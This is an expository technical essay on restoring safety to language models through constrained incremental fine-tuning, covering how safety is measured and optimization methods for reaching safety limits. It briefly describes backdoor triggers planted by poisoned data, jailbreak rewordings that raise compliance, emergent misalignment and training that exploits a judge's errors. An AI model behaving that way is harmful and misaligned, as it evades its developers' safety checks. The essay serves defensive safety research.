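# Restoring Safety to an Unsafe Model Through Incremental Fine-Tuning

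## Unsafe models and what it means to restore them

A language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train a model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and to answer the rest. Some models fail to refuse, either because nobody trained them to or because later training weakened or corrupted what they had learned.

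Restoring safety means training an unsafe model further until its measured behaviour falls within limits the developer has set. The term "restoring" is loose, since some of these models were never safe. Incremental restoration does this in small steps. The developer caps the size of each change to the weights, checks the result, and tries not to damage the model's other abilities.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

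Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida and a law on internet gambling.

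Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than the original training used. The trainer picks a loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs are far from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss is the direction in weight space in which the loss increases fastest. The trainer moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Each move is called a step, or update.

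Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with example answers, and each step makes those answers more probable, token by token. In safety training, the answers are often refusals. Preference training instead uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better, so the model also gets examples of what to avoid. Direct preference optimization (DPO) computes its loss directly from these pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the trainer first fits a second model, the reward model, to people's preferences. The language model then generates its own answers, and the trainer updates its weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

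All of these can change every weight in the model, which takes a lot of compute and memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that needs less of both. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only an addition to it, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, with the rank r much smaller than either d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, the trainable part can be as small as 0.01% of the total. Subtracting BA recovers the original model, which is convenient for restoration. But low rank limits only the shape of an update, not its size, so a large BA can still change the model drastically.

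To cap the size of a step, the developer needs a way to measure it. One option is the distance between the old and new weights. Another is to compare what the two models output, usually by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P and Q are the probabilities that the two models give to each possible output x. The divergence is zero when they agree everywhere and large when P puts weight on outputs that are very unlikely under Q. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result, so the divergence is not a true distance. RLHF commonly subtracts a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model near its starting point.

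A cautious algorithm caps its steps because a gradient describes the slope at the current weights and becomes unreliable further away. The trust region is the set of models close enough to the current one for the gradient to be reliable, and the algorithm takes no step that leaves it.

### The question

Write θ for the model's weights. Each constraint i has a measured rate rᵢ(θ), such as the share of harmful requests that the model answers, and a limit bᵢ. The violation is the total excess over the limits:

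c(θ) = Σ max(0, rᵢ(θ) − bᵢ)

A model is feasible if c(θ) = 0 and infeasible otherwise. A common choice for r is the attack success rate. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute it as the fraction of a fixed set of harmful prompts that the model answers unsafely, as judged by another language model.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey et al., 2026) reports how often several versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model with publicly released intermediate stages, gave unsafe answers. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the rate was 39.0% for the base model, 3.9% for the finished Instruct version and 7.6% for the finished Think version, which was trained to reason at length before answering. If the limit is 5%, the violations are 34, 0 and 2.6 percentage points. On another benchmark, AILuminate, the same Instruct model's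 unsafe rate was 9.8%, which would make it infeasible under that limit. c(θ) therefore depends on the test as well as the model, and a claim that a model is "restored" means little unless it specifies the test.

Write f(θ) for capability loss, for instance the share of a mathematics benchmark that the model gets wrong. Because f is a loss, the capability floor turns into a ceiling F on f. Finally, δ is the largest step allowed, and D(θ, θ′) is the chosen measure of how far apart two models are, in weights or in KL divergence. The question is then:

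Given θ₀ with c(θ₀) > 0, is there a sequence θ₀, θ₁, …, θₙ with D(θₖ₊₁, θₖ) ≤ δ at every step, c(θₙ) = 0 and f(θₙ) ≤ F?

Taking small steps does not rule out reaching any setting of the weights. If some setting is both feasible and capable enough, the developer could reach it from θ₀ by moving in a straight line, in steps shorter than δ. The steps can also be kept small in KL divergence, since a model's outputs change smoothly with its weights. But nobody knows where such a setting is, so the developer has to search for it using gradients and test scores at the current model, estimated from a limited number of prompts. Small steps help because these estimates stay roughly valid from one step to the next, and because a bad step is easy to undo.

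*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) sets up a similar problem. It starts from a fine-tuned model that has lost some of its safety and raises the model's loss on harmful text as far as possible, while letting its loss on ordinary tasks rise by no more than ε = 0.1. The formulation also limits the step to a radius δ, with distance measured so that movement counts as longer in directions where task performance is sensitive. Solving this exactly took too much computation, so in practice the method drops the explicit radius and scales the steps down instead. On Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting model gave harmful responses to 3.0% of test prompts. That would count as restored under a limit of 5% but not under a limit of 1%, and the formulation maximizes loss on harmful text without setting any such limit.

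The more usual formulation in the alignment literature, also used in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), maximizes reward while keeping a cost below a threshold. In restoration, reducing c(θ) comes first until it reaches zero, and until then capability only has to stay above its floor.

### Where unsafe models come from

The simplest case is a model that never had safety training, such as the OLMo 3 base model, at 39.0%. Making it safe means putting it through all of ordinary post-training. The Instruct model's 3.9% shows that this can work, though it takes far more data than a repair normally would. Some released chat models have had only partial safety training. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) tests its method on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 because that model had so little safety tuning. Plain harmful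 requests and five jailbreak methods (ways of wording or altering a prompt to defeat refusals) succeeded 68% to 81% of the time. Eight training steps cut these rates by 82% on average. Plain requests still succeeded 33% of the time, whereas the same method brought that rate close to zero on Qwen3-8B, which had more safety tuning to begin with.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a safe model unsafe. Guo and colleagues took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that refused every harmful prompt in their test and trained it on 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers. Its attack success rate went from 0% to 85.7%. Ten safety examples brought it back to 0%.

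Training a model for reasoning can also make it less safe. VibeThinker-3B is a small model built from Qwen2.5-3B to do well at mathematics and similar problems. Latif and colleagues judged 15.4% of its complete responses to harmful requests unsafe, compared with 10.5% for the Qwen model. Their restoration method lowered the rate to 9.9%, while accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%. The restoration succeeded if the goal was at most 10% unsafe responses and at least 92% accuracy, but it got only about halfway from the original rate to a stricter limit of 5%. The result also comes from a single training run, and the judge model that scored it had supplied the training rewards.

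Fine-tuning on narrow bad data can also make a model unsafe. For example, when a developer fine-tunes a safe model on computer code with security holes, the model can start giving harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied it in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* using several kinds of data, including risky financial advice and answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most down-voted chemistry answers did more damage, but even the most up-voted ones caused some broad misalignment, so developers can't always tell that a dataset is bad by looking at it.

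Finally, someone may have planted a trigger. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how poisoned training examples can teach a model to comply with unsafe requests only in particular contexts. Such a model might refuse to explain how to make a poison unless the prompt contains a certain code word. Its violation could be zero on a test without the code word, so nobody would think to restore it.

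These cases may differ in difficulty. If a model once learned to refuse and still retains what it learned, a small correction may be enough to restore the behaviour. Guo and colleagues found a sign of this in their damaged Llama model. When they forced its answers to begin with words like "I'm sorry", without changing the weights, the attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 34.85%. A base model has no earlier safety training to recover, so the developer has to teach it to refuse.

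The direct evidence is less consistent. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) damaged models with several fine-tuning methods and then tried to realign them. It found that success depended on both the model and the method that did the damage. Most repairs had little effect on Gemma2, a Google model, unless the damage came from ORPO, a form of preference training. DPO generally recovered the most safety but made the models somewhat less useful. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports more consistent success. One safe example was enough to return Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to their earlier level of safety, whether hundreds or thousands of harmful examples had corrupted them. The two results are compatible if the amount of damage matters less than the model and the kind of damage. But both concern models that had been safe before, so neither helps much with a base model.

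Bach and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the differences between models. They compared each model's loss on harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning, and took a high correlation as a sign that the old safety behaviour had survived. The correlation was above 0.99 for the Llama and Qwen models but only about 0.80 for Gemma 2, which fits Gemma 2's resistance to repair. But a Mistral model scored even lower, at 0.77, although Mistral is one of the families that a single example repaired. The correlation may still be meaningful, but it does not yet predict which models will be easy to repair.

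### Prevention, retraining and filtering

Most work on this problem tries to prevent the loss of safety. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes defences that make the model more robust before fine-tuning, defences that act during fine-tuning, and repair afterwards. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second stage. It treats lost safety as forgetting, and its best method replays stored safety examples while the model learns a new task. Defences applied before fine-tuning face a harder problem because, as *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out, the provider has to choose them before any user data arrives. Restoration starts only after safety has been lost, but the developer can then measure the loss.

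Prevention and restoration can also need different constraints. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) defines a set of acceptable models by a condition g(θ) ≤ 0 and corrects each fine-tuning step just enough to keep the model in that set. Here g measures how much worse the model has become on safety examples since the start of fine-tuning. This makes sense for prevention, but a model that was unsafe to begin with would satisfy the condition simply by not getting worse. Restoration therefore needs limits that do not depend on where the model started.

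A developer could retrain an unsafe model from scratch instead of repairing it, but this would take much more computation. Lambert reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, spent 2.8 million GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on pretraining its V3 model and 147,000 on the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. Repairs are generally even smaller than that second stage. Latif and colleagues, for example, used 30 training prompts. Retraining from scratch would also lose any useful skills that later fine-tuning had added, unless the developer repeated that fine-tuning too.

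Filtering is the most serious alternative to restoration. *HyperSafe* (2026) describes a small safety network that runs beside a fine-tuned model, classifies each prompt and sends the harmful ones to a refusal. The network cut harmful responses from between 19% and 31% to below 1%, and average task accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. These results are better than those of several restorations above, but filtering leaves θ and therefore c(θ) unchanged, so anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter. This may not matter much for a model that only its owner operates, but if people can download the model, the safety has to be in the weights.

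## Setting the constraints and measuring the violation

Before the first update, the developer has to decide what will count as restored safety. This means choosing which behaviours to forbid, how much of each to tolerate, which prompts to test with, who or what will judge the answers, how much capability the model must keep, and how often it may refuse harmless requests. A developer who makes these choices after seeing the results can usually find a version of the test that the model passes.

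### What to fix in advance

The list of forbidden behaviours needs a rule for borderline answers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) counts an answer as safe only if the people checking it find no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) is stricter and counts an answer as unsafe if anyone could put its information to malicious use, whatever the user's intention. Advice on which cleaning products never to mix might pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

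Each behaviour also needs its own limit. Suppose a test covers 14 categories equally and the developer sets only one limit, of 1% unsafe answers overall. A model could comply with 14% of the requests in one category, such as weapons, and still pass if it refused everything else.

The judge can matter as much as the prompts. The simplest judge is a program that searches each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any match as a refusal. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) still reports a rate measured this way, alongside scores from a judge model. Guo and colleagues forced their damaged Llama model to begin each answer with an apology. Phrase matching would have counted every answer as a refusal, but their judge model rated over a third of them unsafe.

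Trained judges also give conflicting results. Pandit and colleagues ran two of them on the same 1,000 answers, and one marked 898 safe while the other marked only 230. They attribute the gap mostly to the second judge's sensitivity to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical", which also appear in refusals.

A model that reasons before answering may include harmful instructions in its reasoning even when its final answer is a refusal. Latif and colleagues therefore distinguish an unsafe final answer from unsafe text anywhere in the response. They also treat missing answers separately. VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the unsafe rate to 11.7%, even though the model had not refused any more prompts.

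The developer should also keep the settings for generating answers fixed. Latif and colleagues ran the same set of models twice with settings that always pick the most probable token, which should have given the same answers both times. One retrained model looked 3.0 percentage points less safe than the original model in the first run and 5.5 points safer in the second. For their main results, they switched to eight randomly sampled answers per prompt.

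The capability floor should cover more than one skill. When Guo and colleagues restored the safety of one heavily fine-tuned Llama model, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose by half a point, but its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell by 10.6 points. The model would have met a floor set on MMLU alone.

Even a wide set of capability benchmarks can miss needless refusals. A model that refuses anything that sounds dangerous meets every safety constraint and may keep its mathematics score, but it is much less useful. The usual test is XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process. Human reviewers checked the model that Pandit and colleagues had trained and counted 225 correct answers to harmless prompts and 191 correct refusals of harmful ones. These counts are best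 kept separate because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the second. The share of harmless prompts refused can then have its own limit and enter c(θ) like any other constraint. Latif and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such test, so some of the safety their method restored could have come from refusing too much.

### Separate prompts for training and testing

A low failure rate on the training prompts is weak evidence of safety, because the model may have learned to refuse those requests and little else. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their safety-training prompts from one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and their test prompts from another, HEx-PHI.

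Using the test prompts to choose between models can make the chosen model look safer than it is, even if those prompts were kept out of training. Suppose a developer tests twenty candidate models on 100 new prompts each, and every model has a true failure rate of 2%. Each candidate has a 13% chance of a perfect score, but there is a 94% chance that at least one of the twenty gets one. If the developer keeps that candidate, it will still fail 2% of the time.

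Incremental restoration is especially exposed to this problem because the developer checks the model after every step. The developer needs one set of prompts for training, another to guide the updates, and a third to use once at the end. Latif and colleagues came close, keeping their 200 test prompts out of training and routine validation, but they had already used them to check earlier exploratory runs. Using a different judge for the final check would also help, because training can exploit the first judge's mistakes.

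### Average cost and individual answers

The best-known way to put a safety constraint into training is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced. Annotators compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model R. The harm comparisons, together with labels for which answers are harmful, train a cost model C, whose score is meant to be negative for safe answers and positive for harmful ones. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, write the training problem as:

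maximize E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ τ

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and E is the average over both. π_θ is the model being trained, π_ref is the model it started from, β sets the strength of the KL penalty, and τ is the limit on cost.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as C ≤ 0 for every answer, where C is the answer's cost. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible answer. Their algorithm maximizes reward minus λ times cost. λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below, which eases the pressure to reduce harm.

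A constraint on the average cost lets very safe answers offset unsafe ones. For example, if four answers have costs of −8, −3, 2 and 5 and the limit is zero, the average is −1, so the model meets the constraint even though half of its answers are unsafe. If the first answer became an even firmer refusal, with a cost of −16, the average would drop to −3, but the two unsafe answers would be no safer.

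The attack success rate does not allow this kind of offsetting. In this example, it is 50% no matter how firm the refusals are. A developer who trains with an average cost but checks with a rate may therefore find that the model satisfies the training constraint while c(θ) is still well above zero.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(0, C). The four costs become 0, 0, 2 and 5, with an average of 1.75. Since none of the new costs can be negative, their average is zero only if they are all zero, so requiring a zero average constrains every answer.

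During training, RePO splits each batch of answers into safe and unsafe ones. For safe answers, it trains the model only to increase reward, with no added incentive to make them safer. For unsafe answers, it also penalizes cost, with a weight that can increase up to a cap but never decreases.

Peng and colleagues compared the two methods on Alpaca-7B, a small model with little safety training, using batches of 128 answers. Near the end of training, about a third of the answers in each Safe RLHF batch were still unsafe, while only a few were in each RePO batch. On test prompts, the Safe RLHF model had an average cost of −12.5, far below the limit of zero, yet the cost model still rated 9.4% of its answers unsafe, compared with 3.9% for RePO.

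This supports the argument against average constraints, but RePO did not make the model safe by every measure. When GPT-4o judged answers to a mostly different set of prompts, it rated 28% of the RePO model's answers unsafe, compared with 49% for Safe RLHF. In theory, RePO's objective is equivalent to a constraint on every answer if the penalty can grow without bound and training finds the best possible model. Actual training caps the penalty and may not find that model. Some constrained reinforcement learning methods compromise between average and per-answer constraints by limiting, in each update, the average cost of the worst few percent of answers.

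### Fixed penalties and high-confidence tests

Two other methods offer guarantees, and in both cases the guarantee concerns average cost. The first is CS-RLHF, the method of Pandit and colleagues, where "CS" stands for "certifiable safe". It replaces the changing multiplier of Safe RLHF with a fixed one and maximizes:

E[R] − λ max(0, E[C] − d)

Here d is the cost limit. This looks like RePO, but CS-RLHF takes the average first and then sets a negative result to zero. In the four-answer example with d = 0, the average is −1, so the penalty is zero. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint does not apply to individual answers.

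But their cost model makes offsetting less of a problem. Its scores run from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe, so no answer can be safe enough to cancel out many bad ones. If the average score is at most d, the share of answers scoring 0.5 or more is at most 2d, since otherwise those answers alone would push the average over d. With d = 0.01, at most 2% of answers could score that high, so a strict limit does restrict the failure rate as the cost model measures it.

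The certificate is a theorem. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and λ is at least R_max/ε for some small tolerance ε, then the model that maximizes the objective exceeds the cost limit by at most ε. A model that exceeds the limit by more than ε has a penalty larger than λε, which is at least R_max, so its objective value is negative. Any model within the limit has no penalty and an objective value of at least zero, so a model that exceeds the limit by more than ε cannot be the maximizer.

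The published theorem allows rewards as low as −R_max, but its proof assumes they are not negative. Without that assumption, the same argument needs λ to be twice as large. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty that training adds, and it describes the exact optimum, which training a neural network does not generally find.

The required penalty can be very large. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and the tolerance is 0.01, λ must be at least 1,000. Pandit and colleagues used a moderate value instead, without calculating R_max, because a large penalty can reduce helpfulness. In one experiment with λ = 30, every answer was in the safe region, but many became much less helpful. The results for their main model are good, but much weaker than "certifiable" suggests. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, it gave 14 unsafe answers according to its own cost model, compared with 98 for Safe RLHF.

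Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, test the finished model instead. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets part of the data aside and trains a candidate on the rest. The training constraint is deliberately harsher than the real one, to make the candidate more likely to pass later. The method then scores m answers to the held-out prompts and calculates an upper bound on the average cost:

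U = C̄ + t · s/√m

C̄ is the average cost of these answers, s is their standard deviation, and t is a number from Student's t distribution that depends on m and on δ, the accepted probability of error. The method returns the model if U is within the limit and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

Each run is guaranteed to have at most a δ chance of returning a model whose true average cost is over the limit. This is weaker than a promise that any returned model is probably within the limit. If every candidate were slightly over the limit, a fraction δ or less would pass, but every model that passed would be over the limit.

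For the four answers, with δ = 10%, the formula gives U = −1 + 1.64 × 5.7/2, or about 3.7. The model fails because four answers are too few to be confident about the average. With 400 answers in the same proportions, the average is more certain, so U drops to about −0.7. The model then passes even though half of its answers are still unsafe, because HC-RLHF tests only the average.

The guarantee also assumes that the test prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as users' future prompts, and that the average cost is roughly normally distributed (a variant of the method drops this second condition if costs have known bounds). It applies only to harm as scored by the learned cost model. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may change their prompts over time, including to evade detection, and that this would weaken the guarantee.

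HC-RLHF counts "No Solution Found" as a safe outcome because the developer can fall back on an earlier model. In restoration, the earlier model is the unsafe one, so if the test fails, the developer has to keep training or withhold the model.

### How much a perfect score proves

Whichever method the developer trains with, the final check is a count of unsafe answers on a limited number of prompts. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

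(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

The HEx-PHI rates that Guo and colleagues report are consistent with a set of 330 prompts (7.27%, for instance, is 24 out of 330). With that many prompts, their restored model's score of 0% is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.9%. This is just low enough to meet a limit of 1%, but one failure would raise the bound to about 1.4%. Showing that a model meets a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

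Separate limits for each behaviour make this harder. If the 330 prompts covered 11 behaviours equally, each would have 30, and zero failures in 30 is still consistent with a true failure rate of almost 10%. Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times with δ = 10% and never got an unsafe model. By the same arithmetic, that result is consistent with their guarantee but barely enough to confirm it.

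A measured rate just inside the limit is weak evidence that the true rate is too. The 9.9% that Latif and colleagues report for restored VibeThinker comes from 200 prompts with eight answers each. Answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so the 1,600 answers are not 1,600 independent tests. The standard error is between 0.7 and 2.1 percentage points, depending on how similar the answers are, so the model's true rate may well be over a limit of 10%. A careful developer would call a model feasible only when the upper bound on each rate, not just the measured rate, is within its limit.

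The 3/n bound also requires a judge that never misses an unsafe answer. If the judge misses a share m of them, the bound becomes 3/(n(1 − m)). Pandit and colleagues report that human reviewers found 56 unsafe answers among the 898 that the CS-RLHF cost model had marked safe. If the other 102 answers were all unsafe, the cost model missed 56 of 158 unsafe answers, or 35%. If some of the 102 were safe, it missed a larger share. At a 35% miss rate, the bound for zero failures in 330 prompts would rise from 0.9% to 1.4%.

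If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, even a perfectly safe model will appear to break a 1% limit. Training against such a judge can also teach the model to refuse harmless requests. The Safe RLHF cost model, for example, gave a high harm score to an answer that told a novelist to "call a locksmith or wait".

Unrepresentative prompts can distort the measured failure rate more than either kind of judging error. The bound applies only to requests like those in the test, and people who want harmful answers will look for wordings that get them. When Latif and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in 20 styles, the most effective style raised one small Qwen model's compliance rate from 13.1% to 91.5%. If only 1% of real requests used a style this effective, and the test left it out, the true failure rate would be about 0.9 percentage points higher than the test could detect. Near-copies also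 weaken the test, because 330 prompts made from 33 templates may provide little more evidence than 33 independent prompts, for which the bound is about 9%.

Testing more prompts of the same kind reduces only the sampling error. People also have to check a random sample of the answers the judge marked safe, to account for its mistakes. To make the prompts more representative, the developer has to find new kinds of request, including some that contain possible trigger cues.

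## Choosing a step toward compliance: methods from nonlinear optimization

After setting the limits, the developer must decide which way to move the weights and how far. Researchers in nonlinear optimization, the study of minimizing a function under curved constraints, have worked on this problem for decades because their algorithms often start from points that break the constraints. In restoration, the function to minimize is the capability loss f, and the constraints are the limits on unsafe behaviour.

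### When no allowed step reaches the limit

Take a single constraint and write h(θ) = r(θ) − b for the amount by which the measured rate is over its limit. The violation c(θ) equals h(θ) when h is positive and zero otherwise. Let a be the gradient of h at the current weights. A small step d then changes h by about aᵀd, the sum of the products of matching entries in a and d. Ideally, the step would satisfy two conditions:

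h + aᵀd ≤ 0 (the linearized constraint)

‖d‖ ≤ δ (the step bound)

The linearized constraint asks the step to remove the whole violation, as far as the gradient can predict. The shortest step that does so points straight down the slope of h:

v = −(h / ‖a‖²) a

Its length is h/‖a‖. If δ is smaller than that, no step satisfies both conditions. Suppose a model answers 39% of harmful requests and the limit is 5%. If the gradient predicts that the largest allowed step will lower the rate by 4 percentage points, the developer needs at least nine steps, even if the prediction stays accurate at every step.

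Raising δ would remove the conflict but defeat the purpose of the bound, so Wang, Fang and Na (2026) reject that option in *TR-SSQP*. Their algorithm keeps the bound and requires each step to remove only part of the violation.

An example with two weights, x and y, shows how much the choice of step matters. The model's capability loss is f = ½(x² + 9y²). The constraint is x + y ≥ 2, training starts at (0, 0), and no step may be longer than 0.5. At the start, f is zero, its minimum, but the constraint is violated by 2. The nearest feasible point, (1, 1), is about 1.41 away, so no single step can satisfy the constraint.

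### Normal and tangential steps

One remedy is to split the step into two parts, d = w + t. The normal step w heads toward the constraint and reduces the violation. The tangential step t runs parallel to the constraint's boundary, where the gradient predicts no change in the violation, and reduces f. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, each update goes as follows:

1. Compute v, the shortest step that would satisfy the linearized constraint.
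2. Shorten it if necessary: w = αv, where α = min(1, ζδ/‖v‖). The number ζ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the step bound available to the normal step. Wang and colleagues suggest 0.5.
3. Choose t to make (g + Hw)ᵀt + ½tᵀHt small, subject to aᵀt = 0 and ‖t‖² ≤ δ² − ‖w‖². Here g is the gradient of f, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how f curves.
4. Move to θ + w + t and recompute everything.

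Because aᵀt = 0, the predicted excess after the step is (1 − α)h. In the illustration, the first normal step goes to (0.177, 0.177), where f is 0.156. The tangential step then moves to (0.318, 0.035), where the violation is the same but f is only 0.056. After six such updates, the model reaches (1.8, 0.2), where f is 1.8, the lowest value at any feasible point.

With several constraints, v becomes −Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹h, where h is now a list of excesses and each row of G is the gradient of one constraint. For 14 violated limits, this means computing 14 gradients and solving a 14 × 14 system of equations, which is manageable even for a large model. But the formula fails if the gradients are linearly dependent, and it can produce enormous steps if two of them are almost parallel. That could easily happen when categories of harm overlap.

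*Complexity of an inexact stochastic SQP algorithm for equality constrained optimization* (O'Neill and Tang, 2026) avoids the matrix inverse. Its normal step v only has to make ‖h + Gv‖ smaller than ‖h‖, with the length of v kept within a bound proportional to ‖Gᵀh‖. A short move along −Gᵀh, the steepest-descent direction for ½‖h‖², is enough.

### Weighting directions by their capability cost

The simplest way to restore the model in the illustration is steepest descent on the violation alone. It moves x and y equally and reaches (1, 1) in three steps, with f = 5. If the capability floor requires f to stay at or below 2, the restored model meets the safety limit but falls below the floor. This happens because changing y raises f nine times as much as changing x by the same amount, and the gradient of the violation doesn't reflect that difference.

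A better direction achieves the same predicted reduction at the lowest cost. Since g is zero at the start, a step d raises f by ½dᵀHd. Minimizing this subject to aᵀd = −h gives a step of the form d = −λH⁻¹a. Choosing λ to satisfy the constraint gives:

d = −h H⁻¹a / (aᵀH⁻¹a)

In the illustration, a = (−1, −1), and H has 1 and 9 on its diagonal, so H⁻¹a = (−1, −1/9) and d = (1.8, 0.2). This direction leads straight to the feasible point with the lowest quadratic penalty under H. The distance is 1.81, so the step bound splits it into four steps.

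| Method | Steps | End point | Final f | Highest f on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest descent on the violation | 3 | (1, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Steepest descent, then tangential steps | 6 | (1.8, 0.2) | 1.8 | 5 |
| Normal and tangential parts in each step | 6 | (1.8, 0.2) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Direction weighted by capability cost | 4 | (1.8, 0.2) | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The weighted direction works perfectly here because f is exactly quadratic, the constraint is a straight line, and training starts at the minimum of f. If g is not zero, the algorithm must also account for it, as the tangential step does.

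H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a language model with 8 billion weights it has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. That is far too many to store, so any practical method has to approximate H. The sensitivity-weighted distance that Bach and colleagues use is one such approximation. The recovery step of Constrained Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm, has the same form as d but measures the size of a step by KL divergence.

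### The filter and the restoration phase

The other remedy is to stop trying to reduce f for a while and reduce only the violation. This is called a restoration phase. It is usually part of a filter method, an approach that Roger Fletcher and Sven Leyffer introduced for deciding which steps to keep.

A filter method treats violation and objective as two separate scores. Wächter and Biegler (2003), in *Line Search Filter Methods for Nonlinear Programming*, accept a new point only if it improves at least one of them by a margin:

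c(new) ≤ (1 − γ) c(old), or

f(new) ≤ f(old) − γ c(old)

Here γ is a small positive number, and the two conditions can use different values. Suppose the old point has a violation of 1 and an f of 3, and γ is 0.1. A new point passes if its violation is at most 0.9 or its f is at most 2.9. A point with a violation of 0.95 and an f of 2.95 fails, although it is slightly better on both scores. Without the margins, an algorithm could keep making ever smaller improvements and never reach the limit.

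If the algorithm compared each point only with the one before it, it could go in circles, lowering the violation while raising f and then doing the opposite. It therefore keeps a list of earlier pairs of violation and objective, called the filter, and a new point must pass the same test against every pair on the list. Wächter and Biegler leave out steps that mainly achieve a solid reduction in f, since a run of such steps lowers f every time and cannot return to its starting point.

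Near the limit, the algorithm could otherwise converge to a feasible point with a poor f, so another rule applies there. When the gradient predicts a fall in f that is large relative to the remaining violation, the step must achieve a set fraction of that fall. A developer who plans to stop at the first feasible model above the capability floor needs this rule less.

If the proposed step fails, the algorithm tries a shorter one in the same direction. Ipopt, a widely used solver described in Wächter and Biegler's *On the Implementation of an Interior-Point Filter Line-Search Algorithm* (2004), halves the step each time. The algorithm enters the restoration phase when the trial step is too short to reduce either the violation or f by the required margin. By the linear approximation, a fraction τ of the full step leaves a violation of (1 − τ)c, so the step is too short to reduce the violation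 by enough once τ is below γ. A similar calculation gives the shortest step that could reduce f by enough.

Other filter methods have additional triggers for restoration. The method for control problems in *Global Convergence of a Line-Search Filter Differential Dynamic Programming Method* (2026) also switches to restoration when the constraint gradients are almost linearly dependent. The method in *Trust-region filter algorithms utilizing Hessian information for gray-box optimization* (2025) does so when no step within the step bound satisfies the linearized constraints, as at the start of the illustration.

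During restoration, the algorithm can use any method that lowers the violation. A common choice is to minimize the violation plus a charge for moving away from θₖ, the point where the phase began:

c(θ) + ½ρ‖θ − θₖ‖²

This keeps the weights close to where they were, but closeness is a poor guide to whether the model has kept its capabilities. In the illustration, the nearest feasible point is (1, 1), so for any small enough ρ the phase ends there, with f = 5.

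Restoration ends when it finds a point that passes the acceptance test against both θₖ and the filter. *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* (2026) also requires the violation to fall to a set fraction of its value at θₖ. The algorithm then adds the pair for θₖ to the filter, which prevents a return to θₖ, and resumes normal steps. The violation may still be well above zero when restoration ends, so a developer restoring a language model would have to continue until it reached zero.

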